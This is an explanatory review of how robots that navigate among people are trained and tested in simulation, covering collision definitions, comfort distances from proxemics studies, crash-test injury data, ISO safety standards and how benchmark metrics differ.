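# Safe Navigation Around People for Robots Trained in Simulation: How Collision Avoidance Is Defined and Evaluated

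## Robots moving among people, and how a simulated trial works

Service robots work around people in airports, hospitals, shopping centres and offices, and other robots travel along public pavements. Some have wheels, and others walk on two or four legs. The people around them walk, stop and change direction without warning. Social navigation is the task of reaching a destination among these people without harming, obstructing or disturbing them.

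Researchers mostly train and compare such robots in simulation, where a computer program moves a model robot through a model room with model people in it. Much of the evidence about the robots' safety therefore consists of counts from simulated trials. The meaning of these counts depends on how the program sets up the trial and defines a collision.

### What counts as social navigation

For years the field had no agreed definition of social navigation. After a 2022 symposium, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*. They define a socially navigating robot as one that pursues its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not suffer, and may even improve.

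They break this down into eight principles. Safety means protecting people, other robots and the surroundings. Comfort means not causing annoyance or stress, for instance by keeping a distance and not cutting people off. Legibility means moving so that onlookers can tell where the robot is heading. Politeness applies to both movement and signals, such as a spoken "excuse me" in a narrow corridor. Social competency means following local norms, like the side on which people pass each other. The robot should also understand what others are doing and accommodate it. It should be proactive, for example by taking the initiative when two parties hesitate at the same doorway. Finally, contextual appropriateness means weighing the other seven principles according to the situation. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering the mail.

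For collision avoidance, safety and comfort matter most. Safety depends on whether the robot touches anyone, and a sensor or simulator can count those contacts. Comfort depends on whether the robot comes too close. A robot that passes a few inches from someone may frighten them without injuring them, and Francis and colleagues note that researchers define comfort by how people react. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* that a robot can reach its destination efficiently and still fail by cutting in front of a person or intruding on their space.

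Simulated people have no such reactions to record, so benchmarks (standard sets of trials for comparing robots) use a distance instead, called the proximity threshold. A robot within this distance of a person counts as too close. The usual values come from proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and from robots.

### One episode from start to finish

An episode is one simulated trial. *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) describes its episodes in enough detail to follow step by step. The TASC navigation system is for a commercial wheeled service robot, which the simulator treats as a disc 70 centimetres across when checking for collisions.

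The scene is a walled room ten metres square. Before each training episode, the program places between zero and ten pedestrians on a circle with a radius of 4.5 metres. Each pedestrian walks to the opposite point and back, so many paths cross near the middle. The program places the robot three metres from the centre, facing a random direction, and puts the goal three to seven metres away.

From then on the program repeats one cycle sixty times per simulated second. Each cycle begins when the policy, the rule that turns the robot's input into its next movement, receives a list of 127 numbers. Seven describe the robot's own state, including its speed and the distance and direction of the goal. The rest describe up to fifteen pedestrians, with eight numbers for each, including position, velocity, body radius and an estimate of time to collision, which is how long it would take the robot and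 the person to touch if both kept their present speed and direction. The program copies these numbers from its own record of where everybody is, instead of getting them from a camera or laser scanner, and adds a random error, typically about ten centimetres, to the positions.

The policy then issues a command with a forward speed of up to one metre per second and a turning rate of up to 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) per second to either side. The robot cannot reverse, because the sensors on the physical machine face forward.

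Each pedestrian is a cylinder with a radius of 30 centimetres and a preferred walking speed between 0.6 and 1.2 metres per second, and occasionally stops for one to three seconds. Pedestrians steer around the robot only if it is within two metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them, and they do not slow down for it. Malmir and colleagues chose this because a person who has not noticed a robot does not give way to it.

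The program then checks for collisions by measuring the distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the nearest pedestrian. It counts a collision if that distance is less than the sum of the two radii, 65 centimetres. Malmir and colleagues switched off physical contact between robot and pedestrians because calculating it in thousands of rooms at once made the simulation unstable. A collision is therefore an overlap of two circles on the floor, and involves no force or particular part of the body.

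The episode ends in success if the robot gets within half a metre of the goal. It ends in failure if the robot overlaps a pedestrian, comes too near a wall, or times out after 20 seconds.

Other groups set up their simulated trials differently. *From Cognition to Precognition* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses three-dimensional scans of real building interiors and doesn't give the robot a list of people. The robot receives the position of its goal and a depth image, in which each point holds a distance, and must work out from these where the people are. In *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), the simulated people have jointed skeletons and a walking gait, and the robot must find one person and follow at a safe distance. Its scores are therefore hard to compare with those of robots that only have to get past people.

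The conditions that end an episode also vary. In *FLUX* (2026), the robot has 120 seconds to come within one metre of its target, but the episode also ends if the robot moves less than ten centimetres over more than two seconds. A robot that stands still for three seconds to let somebody pass would therefore end the episode.

### How a robot learns a policy

A programmer can write a policy by hand, and many older systems work that way. Reinforcement learning develops the policy through trial and error instead. In its modern form, deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than a hundred studies that apply deep reinforcement learning to robots among people.

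At every step of an episode the program computes a reward, a single number that rates what has just happened. Reaching the goal typically earns a large positive reward and a collision a large negative one, with smaller amounts along the way. Training adjusts the network to make the total as large as possible over time. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, that total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

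where γ, the discount factor, is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. It settles how far ahead the robot looks. Malmir and colleagues set γ to 0.995, and at sixty steps per second a reward 3.3 seconds away then counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

The network learns in rounds. In each round of TASC, 10,000 copies of the room run side by side for 32 steps. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to make commands that earned more reward than expected more likely, and the copies continue with the updated network. The policy that Malmir and colleagues tested came from round 2,500.

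During training, such a robot learns about people only from the reward and from the people it meets. A proximity penalty is a negative reward for being near a person before any contact. Without one, the robot has little reason to stay farther from people than it must to avoid touching them.

### The rules that move the simulated people

Simulators control how people move with a rule called a pedestrian model, and a few of these models recur throughout the research. One is the social force model, which treats each pedestrian as an object pulled towards a goal and pushed away by walls, other people and, in some versions, the robot. TASC uses a simplified version.

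In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each agent chooses a velocity that avoids its neighbours, assuming that each side does half of the avoiding. Malmir and colleagues observe that real pedestrians do not reliably do their half. One remedy, described in *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), is to give each ORCA pedestrian a one-in-four chance of ignoring the robot for a whole episode. These pedestrians sometimes walk into the robot, so it has to learn to yield.

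Replay moves the simulated people along paths that real people took. The episodes in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) come from videos that pedestrians filmed while walking. The robot takes the place of the person filming and must reach a point at least 15 metres further on, among the recorded passers-by. The recorded people cannot respond to the robot, and Francis and colleagues warn that their movement stops being realistic once the robot does something the original walker did not. People on scripted paths, as in *SONG* (2026), cannot respond either, so the robot must do all the adjusting.

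A learned predictor is a model trained on recordings of people walking, and it generates new movement from the patterns it has learned. It can respond to the robot, but the recordings limit how well it does so.

### Success rate and path length

After hundreds or thousands of episodes, researchers reduce the outcomes to a few scores. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal under the benchmark's rules. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) defines the collision rate as the share of episodes with at least one collision, and the timeout rate as the share in which time runs out first. The human collision rate counts only collisions with people.

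Success rate takes no account of detours. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL, which has become a standard score for robot navigation:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it succeeds in half of its episodes, taking the shortest path each time, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

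Anderson and colleagues devised SPL for navigation in general, and it suits crowded places less well. The 2021 paper *Success Weighted by Completion Time* criticises SPL for ignoring time. A pause doesn't lower the score because it doesn't lengthen the path, while a detour does, even if the robot takes it to give a family more room. *FLUX* also reports the average length of successful paths, on the grounds that the shortest path is often unsafe when people are moving about.

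Both scores also treat all failures alike. Suppose two robots each succeed in 80 episodes out of 100. In the remaining 20, one robot runs into a person and the other waits until time runs out. Their success rates are identical, and their SPL may be too. A temporary stop is the safer failure among real people, as Malmir and colleagues say of their own system. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is reported with the human collision rate. Francis and colleagues recommend reporting both, together with timeouts and the robot's smallest distance from a person.

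### Why researchers simulate, and where simulation can mislead

Trial and error is a poor way for a robot to learn around real people, because its errors can include collisions. Puig and colleagues list safety first among the obstacles to training and testing with human participants, followed by the difficulty of scaling up, the cost, and the difficulty of giving every robot the same test. A simulator eases all of these. The TASC policy gathered about 150 days of driving experience in roughly nine hours on a single graphics processor. Simulated trials can also be repeated exactly, unlike trials with real pedestrians. Francis and colleagues advise using simulation to weed out bad policies before running them on a robot that could hurt someone, although participants in their symposium held that it cannot replace real-world tests.

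The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference between how well a given policy performs in simulation and how well it performs in reality. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap if the policy tolerates the differences. Sim-to-real transfer refers to how well behaviour in simulation carries over to the real world.

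One gap between simulation and reality is in sensing. Simulated depth cameras tend to return clean distances, whereas real cameras' measurements become less reliable with range and have missing data at the edges of objects. The gap is larger still between TASC's simulator and a real corridor, because a physical robot must first detect each person and keep track of them when someone else walks in between.

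The robot's own motion also differs between simulation and reality. In most simulators, motors carry out a command at once, but real motors lag, and a draining battery weakens them. At one metre per second, a robot travels another ten centimetres towards whoever is in front of it during a delay of a tenth of a second.

A policy may also learn to rely on faults in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated robots took shortcuts through space that no real robot could cross. The same paper cites a finding that simpler simulators can sometimes produce policies that transfer better to real robots, so making a simulator more realistic will not necessarily solve the problem.

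Human behaviour is harder to simulate than a motor. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as complex, dependent on context and often irrational, while simulators use simple agents with preset movement patterns and a few basic reactions. Training on real recordings does not remove the problem if the test is simulated. *Ratatouille* (2025) reports such a test and acknowledges that its simulated people move differently from real ones.

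Simulated people can be more or less accommodating than real ones. ORCA pedestrians, which always do their share to avoid a collision, are more accommodating than many real pedestrians. But Puig and colleagues found the opposite when they had 30 volunteers steer the simulated person by keyboard and mouse to tidy a house with a robot. The volunteers adapted to the robot more than the programmed partners had, and moved aside to let it pass.

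## How much distance and contact people tolerate: experiments, crash tests and safety standards

A proximity threshold can come from experiments on how close people let a robot come, or from tests of what a robot does to a body it hits. Robotics researchers often take it instead from the distances that the American anthropologist Edward Hall published in the 1960s to describe how people space themselves around one another.

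### Hall's zones

Hall, who coined the word proxemics in 1963, divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone, for embracing and whispering, extends to 18 inches (about 0.45 metres). The personal zone, for friends and family, extends to four feet (about 1.2 metres). The social zone, for acquaintances, extends to 12 feet, and the public zone lies beyond that.

Hall based his zones on observations and interviews, mostly with healthy middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States, many of them in business and the professions. He tied each zone to what people can see, hear, smell and reach. In the intimate zone, a person can feel another's body heat. At the outer edge of the personal zone, two people can just touch fingers if both stretch out an arm. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall warned that the figures described only this group, not Americans in general.

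Hall's zones also describe people interacting with each other, usually while standing or sitting, whereas a robot in a corridor is mostly passing people. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which pedestrians tried to keep about 80 centimetres from others as they passed. That distance is well inside the personal zone, which Hall's scheme reserves for friends, so strangers on foot routinely enter it.

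Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, observe that many robotics studies still use Hall's zones unchanged, although the boundaries are different around robots. Moujahid, Robb and colleagues (2023), in *Come Closer*, studied a robot receptionist that could not move, so visitors chose the distance themselves. The distances did not match Hall's, and people stood closer when the robot had an introverted manner than when it had an extroverted one. Moujahid and colleagues proposed a separate set of zones for robots.

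### Letting people stop the robot

A more direct way to find a limit is to give people a stop button. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) seated 41 people from a university community and had a humanoid robot walk towards each of them from 3.5 metres away, at 0.4 metres per second. The robot, a Booster T1, is 1.18 metres tall and weighs about 30 kilograms. Each person pressed a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. They did this eight times, in a narrow room and a wide one, with the robot's arms in four positions, from hanging down to stretching 45 centimetres forward.

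With its arms down, the robot stopped on average 62 centimetres away in the narrow room and 66 centimetres away in the wide one. With its arms straight out, it stopped about 98 centimetres away in both. These distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so part of the increase reflects the length of the arms. People kept the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its hands reached 45 centimetres farther forward, so the hands ended up closer to them than the robot's chest had been before. The experiment can't show whether people were judging by the chest, the hands or the whole shape.

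An average like this makes a poor threshold, because many people wanted the robot to stop sooner. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the 80th percentile, meaning that four out of five stops happened at that distance or closer. It was 88 centimetres with the robot's arms down and 147 with them straight out. They estimated that about 8% of people would stop a robot 1.10 metres away if its arms were down, and about 36% if they were straight out.

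Room width had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot, but 36 of the 41 participants said they felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room. Their pupils also widened more there, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort. Distance measurements can therefore miss people's dislike of a situation.

### Passing distances

Stopping distances suit a robot that approaches someone to hand over an object or start a conversation. For a robot that only passes by, researchers usually fix the distance and ask people how it felt. In an early corridor study with ten people, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) found that people were less comfortable when the robot entered the intimate zone, but did not think it needed to keep very far away. According to Jafari and colleagues, the study tested distances of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, and 40 scored best. Since 40 was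 the largest distance tested, the best distance could be larger.

Neggers and colleagues tried a much wider range. They had 32 people walk along a marked line while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove past in the other direction at 0.35 metres per second. The passing distance varied between 50 and 130 centimetres, and people rated their comfort on a scale from one to seven. The average rose from 4.1 at 50 centimetres to 6.7 at 110. From 90 centimetres on, each extra ten centimetres made no significant difference. The ratings fit a curve of this form:

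comfort = 1 + a × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here d is the passing distance, a is how far the ratings can rise above the minimum of one, and σ is the width of the curve. A larger σ means people need more distance before they feel comfortable. The curve rises smoothly, with no step at 45 centimetres or anywhere else, so someone must decide how much comfort is enough to get a threshold from it. Neggers and colleagues use a rating of six as an example, which gives 80 centimetres, but call the choice of rating arbitrary.

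The ratings also depended on the order of the passes. Comfort averaged 6.2 when each pass was wider than the last and 5.6 when each was closer, although the distances were the same. People were probably comparing each pass with the previous one.

The 80 centimetres is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person, which leaves only about 36 centimetres between their edges. By the same conversion, the closest passes left a gap of about six centimetres, and people still rated them near the middle of the scale. Anyone who copies one of Hall's distances into a program also has to choose whether to measure it between centres or edges. In the TASC simulator, robot and pedestrian touch when their centres are 65 centimetres apart, so a limit of 45 centimetres between centres would never take effect.

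### Speed, direction and the robot's body

A fast robot needs more room than a slow one to leave people equally comfortable. In a second experiment, Neggers and colleagues drove an industrial robot 1.21 metres tall past 21 people at four speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. Comfort generally fell as speed rose, but at wider distances people were less comfortable with the robot moving at 0.35 metres per second than at 0.8. At the slower speed they often had to wait for the robot to finish its run, which may have annoyed them or felt awkward.

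Jafari and colleagues tested a faster robot, which met 32 volunteers in a hallway at either 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. An operator steered it by remote control, though the volunteers believed it was driving itself. Average comfort on a five-point scale was 4.0 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher. Comfort was slightly more strongly related to the shortest time to collision during an encounter (0.27) than to the shortest distance (0.22), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 the strongest possible. Both relationships are weak and the difference is small, so the study gives only modest support for using time to collision instead of distance.

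People are less comfortable with a robot behind them than in front because they can't see it. They rated the industrial robot 4.6 on average when it overtook them and 5.5 when it came towards them and passed. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, an earlier pair of studies by the same group, also found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front, especially if it was humanoid. A circle centred on a person therefore gives too little room behind or too much in front.

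The evidence on which side people prefer a robot to pass is weaker. People preferred oncoming robots on their right and overtaking robots on their left, but the robot had a fault that made it drift about 15 centimetres to its own left over five metres. In both situations, the drift carried the robot towards people when it passed on the side they disliked and away from them when it passed on the side they preferred, so the fault may explain the whole preference.

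In *Understanding Dynamic Human-Robot Proxemics in the Case of Four-Legged Canine-Inspired Robots*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2023) asked 32 people to carry a cup across a room while Spot, a dog-shaped robot made by Boston Dynamics, walked nearby. Cameras recorded the smallest distance each person kept. It averaged 1.10 metres when Spot walked forwards or backwards, but 1.35 metres when it walked sideways, a movement most wheeled robots cannot make. People also kept farther away when Spot pointed the camera on its arm at them, at 1.32 metres against 1.10 without this "gaze". Participants could choose their own path, so these are the distances they kept when they had room. They may well have put up with less in a narrow corridor.

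People tend to want slightly more distance from humanoid robots than from machine-like ones. Seated people preferred a robot 1.2 metres tall to one 1.4 metres tall, but standing people showed no preference. *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that body position also affects the distance people prefer, so it seated its participants on a high chair to match a standing robot.

### Who the people were

Some of the variation in preferred distance comes from differences between people. In *A personalized robot companion?*, Syrdal, Koay and colleagues (2007) looked for such differences among 33 people whom a robot approached to talk, to interact physically or for no purpose. Gao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that spatial preferences vary substantially from person to person.

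Familiarity with robots is one possible reason. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) was an early attempt to separate the influence of the person from that of the robot, and Xu and colleagues cite it to support the idea that people who know robots stand closer. In Xu and colleagues' own results with Spot, however, the twelve people with robot experience stayed slightly farther away on average (1.24 metres) than the twenty without it (1.16 metres), though the difference was small enough to be chance.

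These robot experiments can't show whether people in one country want more room than people in another, although Hall considered culture decisive for distances between people. The groups that ran them, in the Netherlands, Scotland, Taiwan and China, each used a different robot and a different task. Their volunteers were also mostly young adults, many recruited through universities, so the results provide little evidence about children or frail older people.

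A meta-analysis might average out some of these differences, but getting the necessary data from published articles is difficult. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) note in the data for their review, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, that they had to get some of the information by email and estimate some from the figures and text of the original articles. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues report in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* that the review also found a lack of research on how circumstances affect distance. They then tested the effects of room size and of how much people had to keep in mind.

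### What a collision does to a body

Comfort ratings do not measure how badly a robot could hurt someone. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) tested this at a Swiss car-crash test centre in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. Their robot, Qolo, is a mobility device for people with lower-body disabilities. It weighs 60 kilograms empty, about as much as a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kilograms with an adult dummy on board. They used a rail to drive it into a dummy representing either a child aged three to five (1.05 metres tall, 15 kilograms) or a man (1.8 metres tall, 81.5 kilograms).

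The crash tests used speeds of about 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. The highest speed is relevant even to slower indoor robots because the closing speed is what matters in a crash. A robot travelling at 1.6 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.5 have a closing speed of 3.1 metres per second.

For the head, Paez-Granados and Billard used the head injury criterion (HIC), a standard measure in car safety:

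HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

Here ā is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. The calculation considers every interval of up to 15 milliseconds. The exponent gives a short, violent jolt more weight than a long, gentle push. Engineers convert the result into the probability of a serious injury (level three or higher on the abbreviated injury scale used in car crash tests). A HIC of 500 corresponds to a 5% probability, which the car industry treats as acceptable.

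| Speed at impact | Child's head | Child's chest | Adult's shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | HIC 10 | no significant risk of serious injury | 8% risk of fracture |
| 1.5 m/s | HIC 44 | no significant risk of serious injury | 15% risk of fracture |
| 3.1 m/s | HIC 549, 14% risk of serious injury | 32% risk of serious injury (60 kg robot), 51% (133 kg) | 33% risk of fracture |

Raising the speed from 1.5 to 3.1 metres per second multiplied the child's head score by twelve. The child also fared worse than the adult because a bumper that hits a man's shin can hit a small child's chest or head.

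Mass mattered less than one might expect. To cover more cases than they could crash, Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a computer model of head impacts to their measurements. In this model the severity depends on the combined mass m of the robot (mᵣ) and the head (mₕ):

m = 1 / (1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ)

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kilograms, so m is 2.4 kilograms for a 20-kilogram robot and 2.7 for a 200-kilogram one. Making the robot ten times heavier barely changes how hard it hits the head, because the head is so light that either robot knocks it aside. Only robots below about ten kilograms hit much less hard. In the chest tests, the heavier robot did carry a higher risk, so the rule doesn't apply to the whole body.

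The model predicts a 5% risk of skull fracture in children at a closing speed of 1.41 metres per second, which a robot moving at one metre per second can reach if a child walks into it. In the simulations, a rubber covering lowered the head injury score by up to 93%. The model also predicts that a robot could give a small child a concussion at 0.15 metres per second, but this prediction is much less certain, and the speed is far below any used in the crash tests.

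Falls were dangerous at every speed. The child dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough to cause a probable serious injury in seven of 14 trials, and the adult dummy's head did in one of three. Dummies can't put out a hand or take a step to recover, so the tests measure how much harm a fall can do, but not how often a bump would make a person fall.

The percentages have other limits. The tests used only two sizes of dummy, and injury data for children are so scarce that Paez-Granados and Billard scaled children's injury probabilities from adult data. They also estimate that women under 40 have 1.68 times the shin fracture risk of men the same age, a difference that tests with a male dummy cannot measure.

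### How standards limit force and pressure

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on safety for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. According to The Robot Report, its contents have since become part of a revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots.

The specification permits some contact between a moving robot and a worker if the force and pressure stay below the limits for each part of the body. Paez-Granados and Billard explain that these limits aim to keep contact below an acceptable threshold of pain, which is much stricter than avoiding serious injury. When a robot presses or traps someone, the limit is 140 newtons for the chest (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms), 130 for the lower leg and 65 for the face. A separate pressure limit covers small or sharp surfaces,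 which can hurt at a low total force.

The specification doubles its limits for most of the body, but not the head, when an impact is brief and the person can recoil. The chest limit is then 280 newtons. In the crash tests at 3.1 metres per second, the force on the child's chest peaked at about 1,260 newtons, four and a half times that limit, which is set for working adults.

These rules do not fully suit a robot in a shopping centre, where people are untrained and some are children. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots. Its published edition dates from 2014, and a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The second edition covers robots in personal and commercial use and bases its requirements partly on the conditions under which a robot and a person make contact.

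Gao and colleagues note that the industrial standards do not define how close a robot may come before people object.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

ISO/TS 15066 also offers a way to avoid contact with a moving robot altogether. The robot monitors its distance from people and stops before anyone can reach it. The distance it needs is the protective separation distance:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

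Sₕ is how far the person walks before the robot stops. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels while reacting, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a part of the body can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Zᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the robot does not measure the person's speed, the specification's default is 1.6 metres per second straight towards the robot.

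Suppose a mobile robot travels at one metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by two metres per second every second. Braking takes 0.5 seconds, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds before the robot stops. The robot travels 0.20 metres while reacting and 0.25 metres while braking. With 0.10 metres added for error in the person's position, 0.05 metres for error in the robot's, and C set to zero for simplicity, the total is 1.72 metres. The next table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster robot with the same reaction time and brakes.

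| Robot speed | Braking time | Person walks | Robot travels | Position errors | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.72 m | 0.16 m | 0.15 m | 1.03 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.50 s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 0.15 m | 1.72 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 s | 1.92 m | 1.40 m | 0.15 m | 3.47 m |

When the robot moves at one metre per second, the person's movement accounts for almost two-thirds of the separation needed. Doubling the robot's speed to two metres per second doubles that separation, so a fixed radius is either too short at the higher speed or longer than necessary at the lower one.

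People are also comfortable with much shorter distances than these. Neggers and colleagues' volunteers gave a rating of six out of seven to passes that left about 36 centimetres between robot and person. With the figures used here, no moving robot could satisfy the formula at that gap, because the person would cover 32 centimetres during the reaction time and the position errors take up another 15. Such passes work because people walk past the robot instead of turning into it. A robot that relies on this needs to be slow, light or soft enough that a mistake does little harm.

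### Robots that balance

The formula assumes that a robot can brake and then stand still safely. A humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so the usual emergency stop, cutting the power, can make it fall. In a report on humanoids, the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still.

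The proposal for a new ISO standard identified a gap in the standards for actively balancing robots at industrial sites. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings. The new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in 2028. The standard will cover only industrial sites, so it will not apply to a humanoid that greets customers in a shop.

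Gao and colleagues' experiment also shows that people can be comfortable at a distance that isn't safe if the robot falls. If their 1.18-metre robot toppled forwards, its head would land more than a metre from its feet. When the robot's arms were down, at least four out of five people let it come closer than that.

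## How simulators define a collision with a person and an intrusion on personal space

Simulator developers must choose a shape for the robot, a shape for the person and a distance that counts as too close. Research groups choose differently, so the same drive past a person can score perfectly in one benchmark and poorly in another.

### The shapes that touch

The simplest choice, as in TASC, is to model the robot and the person as discs on the floor, with radii rᵣ and rₕ. Social-HM3D, Gong and colleagues' benchmark of scanned building interiors, uses 0.25 metres for the robot and 0.30 metres for the person, so contact begins when their centres are 0.55 metres apart.

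A disc does not fit the shape of a long robot. Habitat 3.0 represents the dog-shaped robot Spot as two upright cylinders, one at the centre of its body and one at the front. Puig and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the camera on the robot's arm from passing through walls, while still letting the robot through cluttered rooms. The part of the rear that extends beyond the central cylinder is uncovered, so a robot turning in place could swing its rear through a person without the simulator registering a collision.

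*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* models the robot as a rectangle 0.7 metres long and 0.5 metres wide, and people as discs with a radius of 0.25 metres. The distance between their centres when they touch therefore depends on direction. It is 0.50 metres if the person is directly beside the robot, 0.60 metres if straight ahead and 0.68 metres if off a corner.

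*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli et al., 2026) defines a collision as the robot touching a pedestrian's shoe. Many mobile robots carry a laser scanner 10 to 20 centimetres above the floor, where the beam hits shins. A shoe sticks out 20 to 30 centimetres in front of the ankle, below the beam, so the robot can run into a foot it has not detected. Each simulated pedestrian therefore has three sets of shapes: a disc with a radius of 0.4 metres that governs how pedestrians push past one another, two small discs for the legs that the scanner detects, and two rectangles 30 centimetres long for the shoes. The robot is a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres.

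Representing people by their shoes is sensible for a low robot like the TurtleBot 4 that Vaglio and colleagues used. A tall robot can also hit a swinging arm or a shopping bag, and neither shoes nor a fixed-size disc represents these.

Vaglio and colleagues also trained a policy among disc-shaped pedestrians and tested it among pedestrians with legs. It hit something while moving forward in 24.5% of episodes, compared with 3.3% for the policy trained among pedestrians with legs. Switching from discs to legs changes both what the scanner detects and where contact begins, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the collision shape.

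### What happens after a contact

Most of these simulators end the episode at the first contact, so each episode contains at most one collision and doesn't show whether the robot would have backed away or kept pushing. They also count brushing a person's sleeve the same as hitting someone head-on at full speed, although the crash tests with dummies show how much speed matters.

A simulator can treat collisions differently from task to task. In Habitat 3.0, when the robot has to find and follow a person, touching that person ends the episode. But when Puig and colleagues had volunteers tidy a house with the robot, every episode succeeded, even though the robot and the person collided in 12% or 13% of them.

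Counting episodes also makes the collision rate depend on how far the robot travels. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of touching somebody in each metre. Its collision rate would be 14% in 15-metre episodes and 18% in 20-metre episodes, even if it behaved the same way in both. None of these benchmarks reports contacts per kilometre or per person passed, which would allow a fairer comparison.

A simulator that compares positions only once per step can miss a graze. If Gong and colleagues' two discs approach at 2.6 metres per second and overlap by one centimetre at the closest point, the overlap lasts 0.08 seconds. It may fall between two checks in a program that checks ten times per second, whereas TASC, which checks sixty times per second, would detect it.

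### Thresholds for coming too close

Francis and colleagues illustrate comfort with the outer limits of Hall's intimate and personal zones, 0.45 and 1.2 metres. Benchmarks use these distances and several others.

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with a social navigation track built on Social-HM3D. The track's threshold is 0.5 metres, whereas Gong and colleagues give 1.0 metre for the same benchmark. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) uses the shortest distances, 0.25 and 0.45 metres.

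| Source | Threshold | What the score measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 0.5 m | share of time at or beyond the threshold | higher |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.0 m | personal space compliance | higher |
| Vaglio and colleagues | 0.5 m | share of time beyond the threshold | higher |
| Soualhi and colleagues | 0.25 m and 0.45 m | share of time inside, in successful episodes only | lower |
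| *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* | 0.45 m and 1.2 m | seconds per episode inside | lower |
| Puig and colleagues | band from 1 m to 2 m | share of the possible following time spent in the band, facing the person | higher |

With a threshold δ and T time steps, personal space compliance is

PSC = (number of steps in which every person is at least δ away) / T

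Soualhi and colleagues use "social compliance" for the opposite quantity, the share of time the robot spends inside the zone. A social compliance of 7% is therefore a good result in their paper, but in the RoboSense Challenge it would mean that the robot was almost always too close to somebody. Subtracting one score from 100% gives the other only if the thresholds match.

The band in Habitat 3.0 serves a different purpose, because a robot that follows someone can also be too far away. In the training reward, Puig and colleagues measure distance along the shortest walkable path instead of in a straight line, so a person half a metre away on the other side of a wall may count as several metres away. With straight-line distance and no check for walls, the robot would count as intruding on that person's space.

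### Distance between centres or between surfaces

Benchmarks also differ in whether they measure distance between centres or between surfaces. With Gong and colleagues' radii, the robot and the person collide when their centres are 0.55 metres apart, so a threshold of 0.5 metres between centres could never detect an intrusion before a collision. If the 0.5 metres is measured between surfaces, the centres must stay at least 1.05 metres apart to avoid an intrusion.

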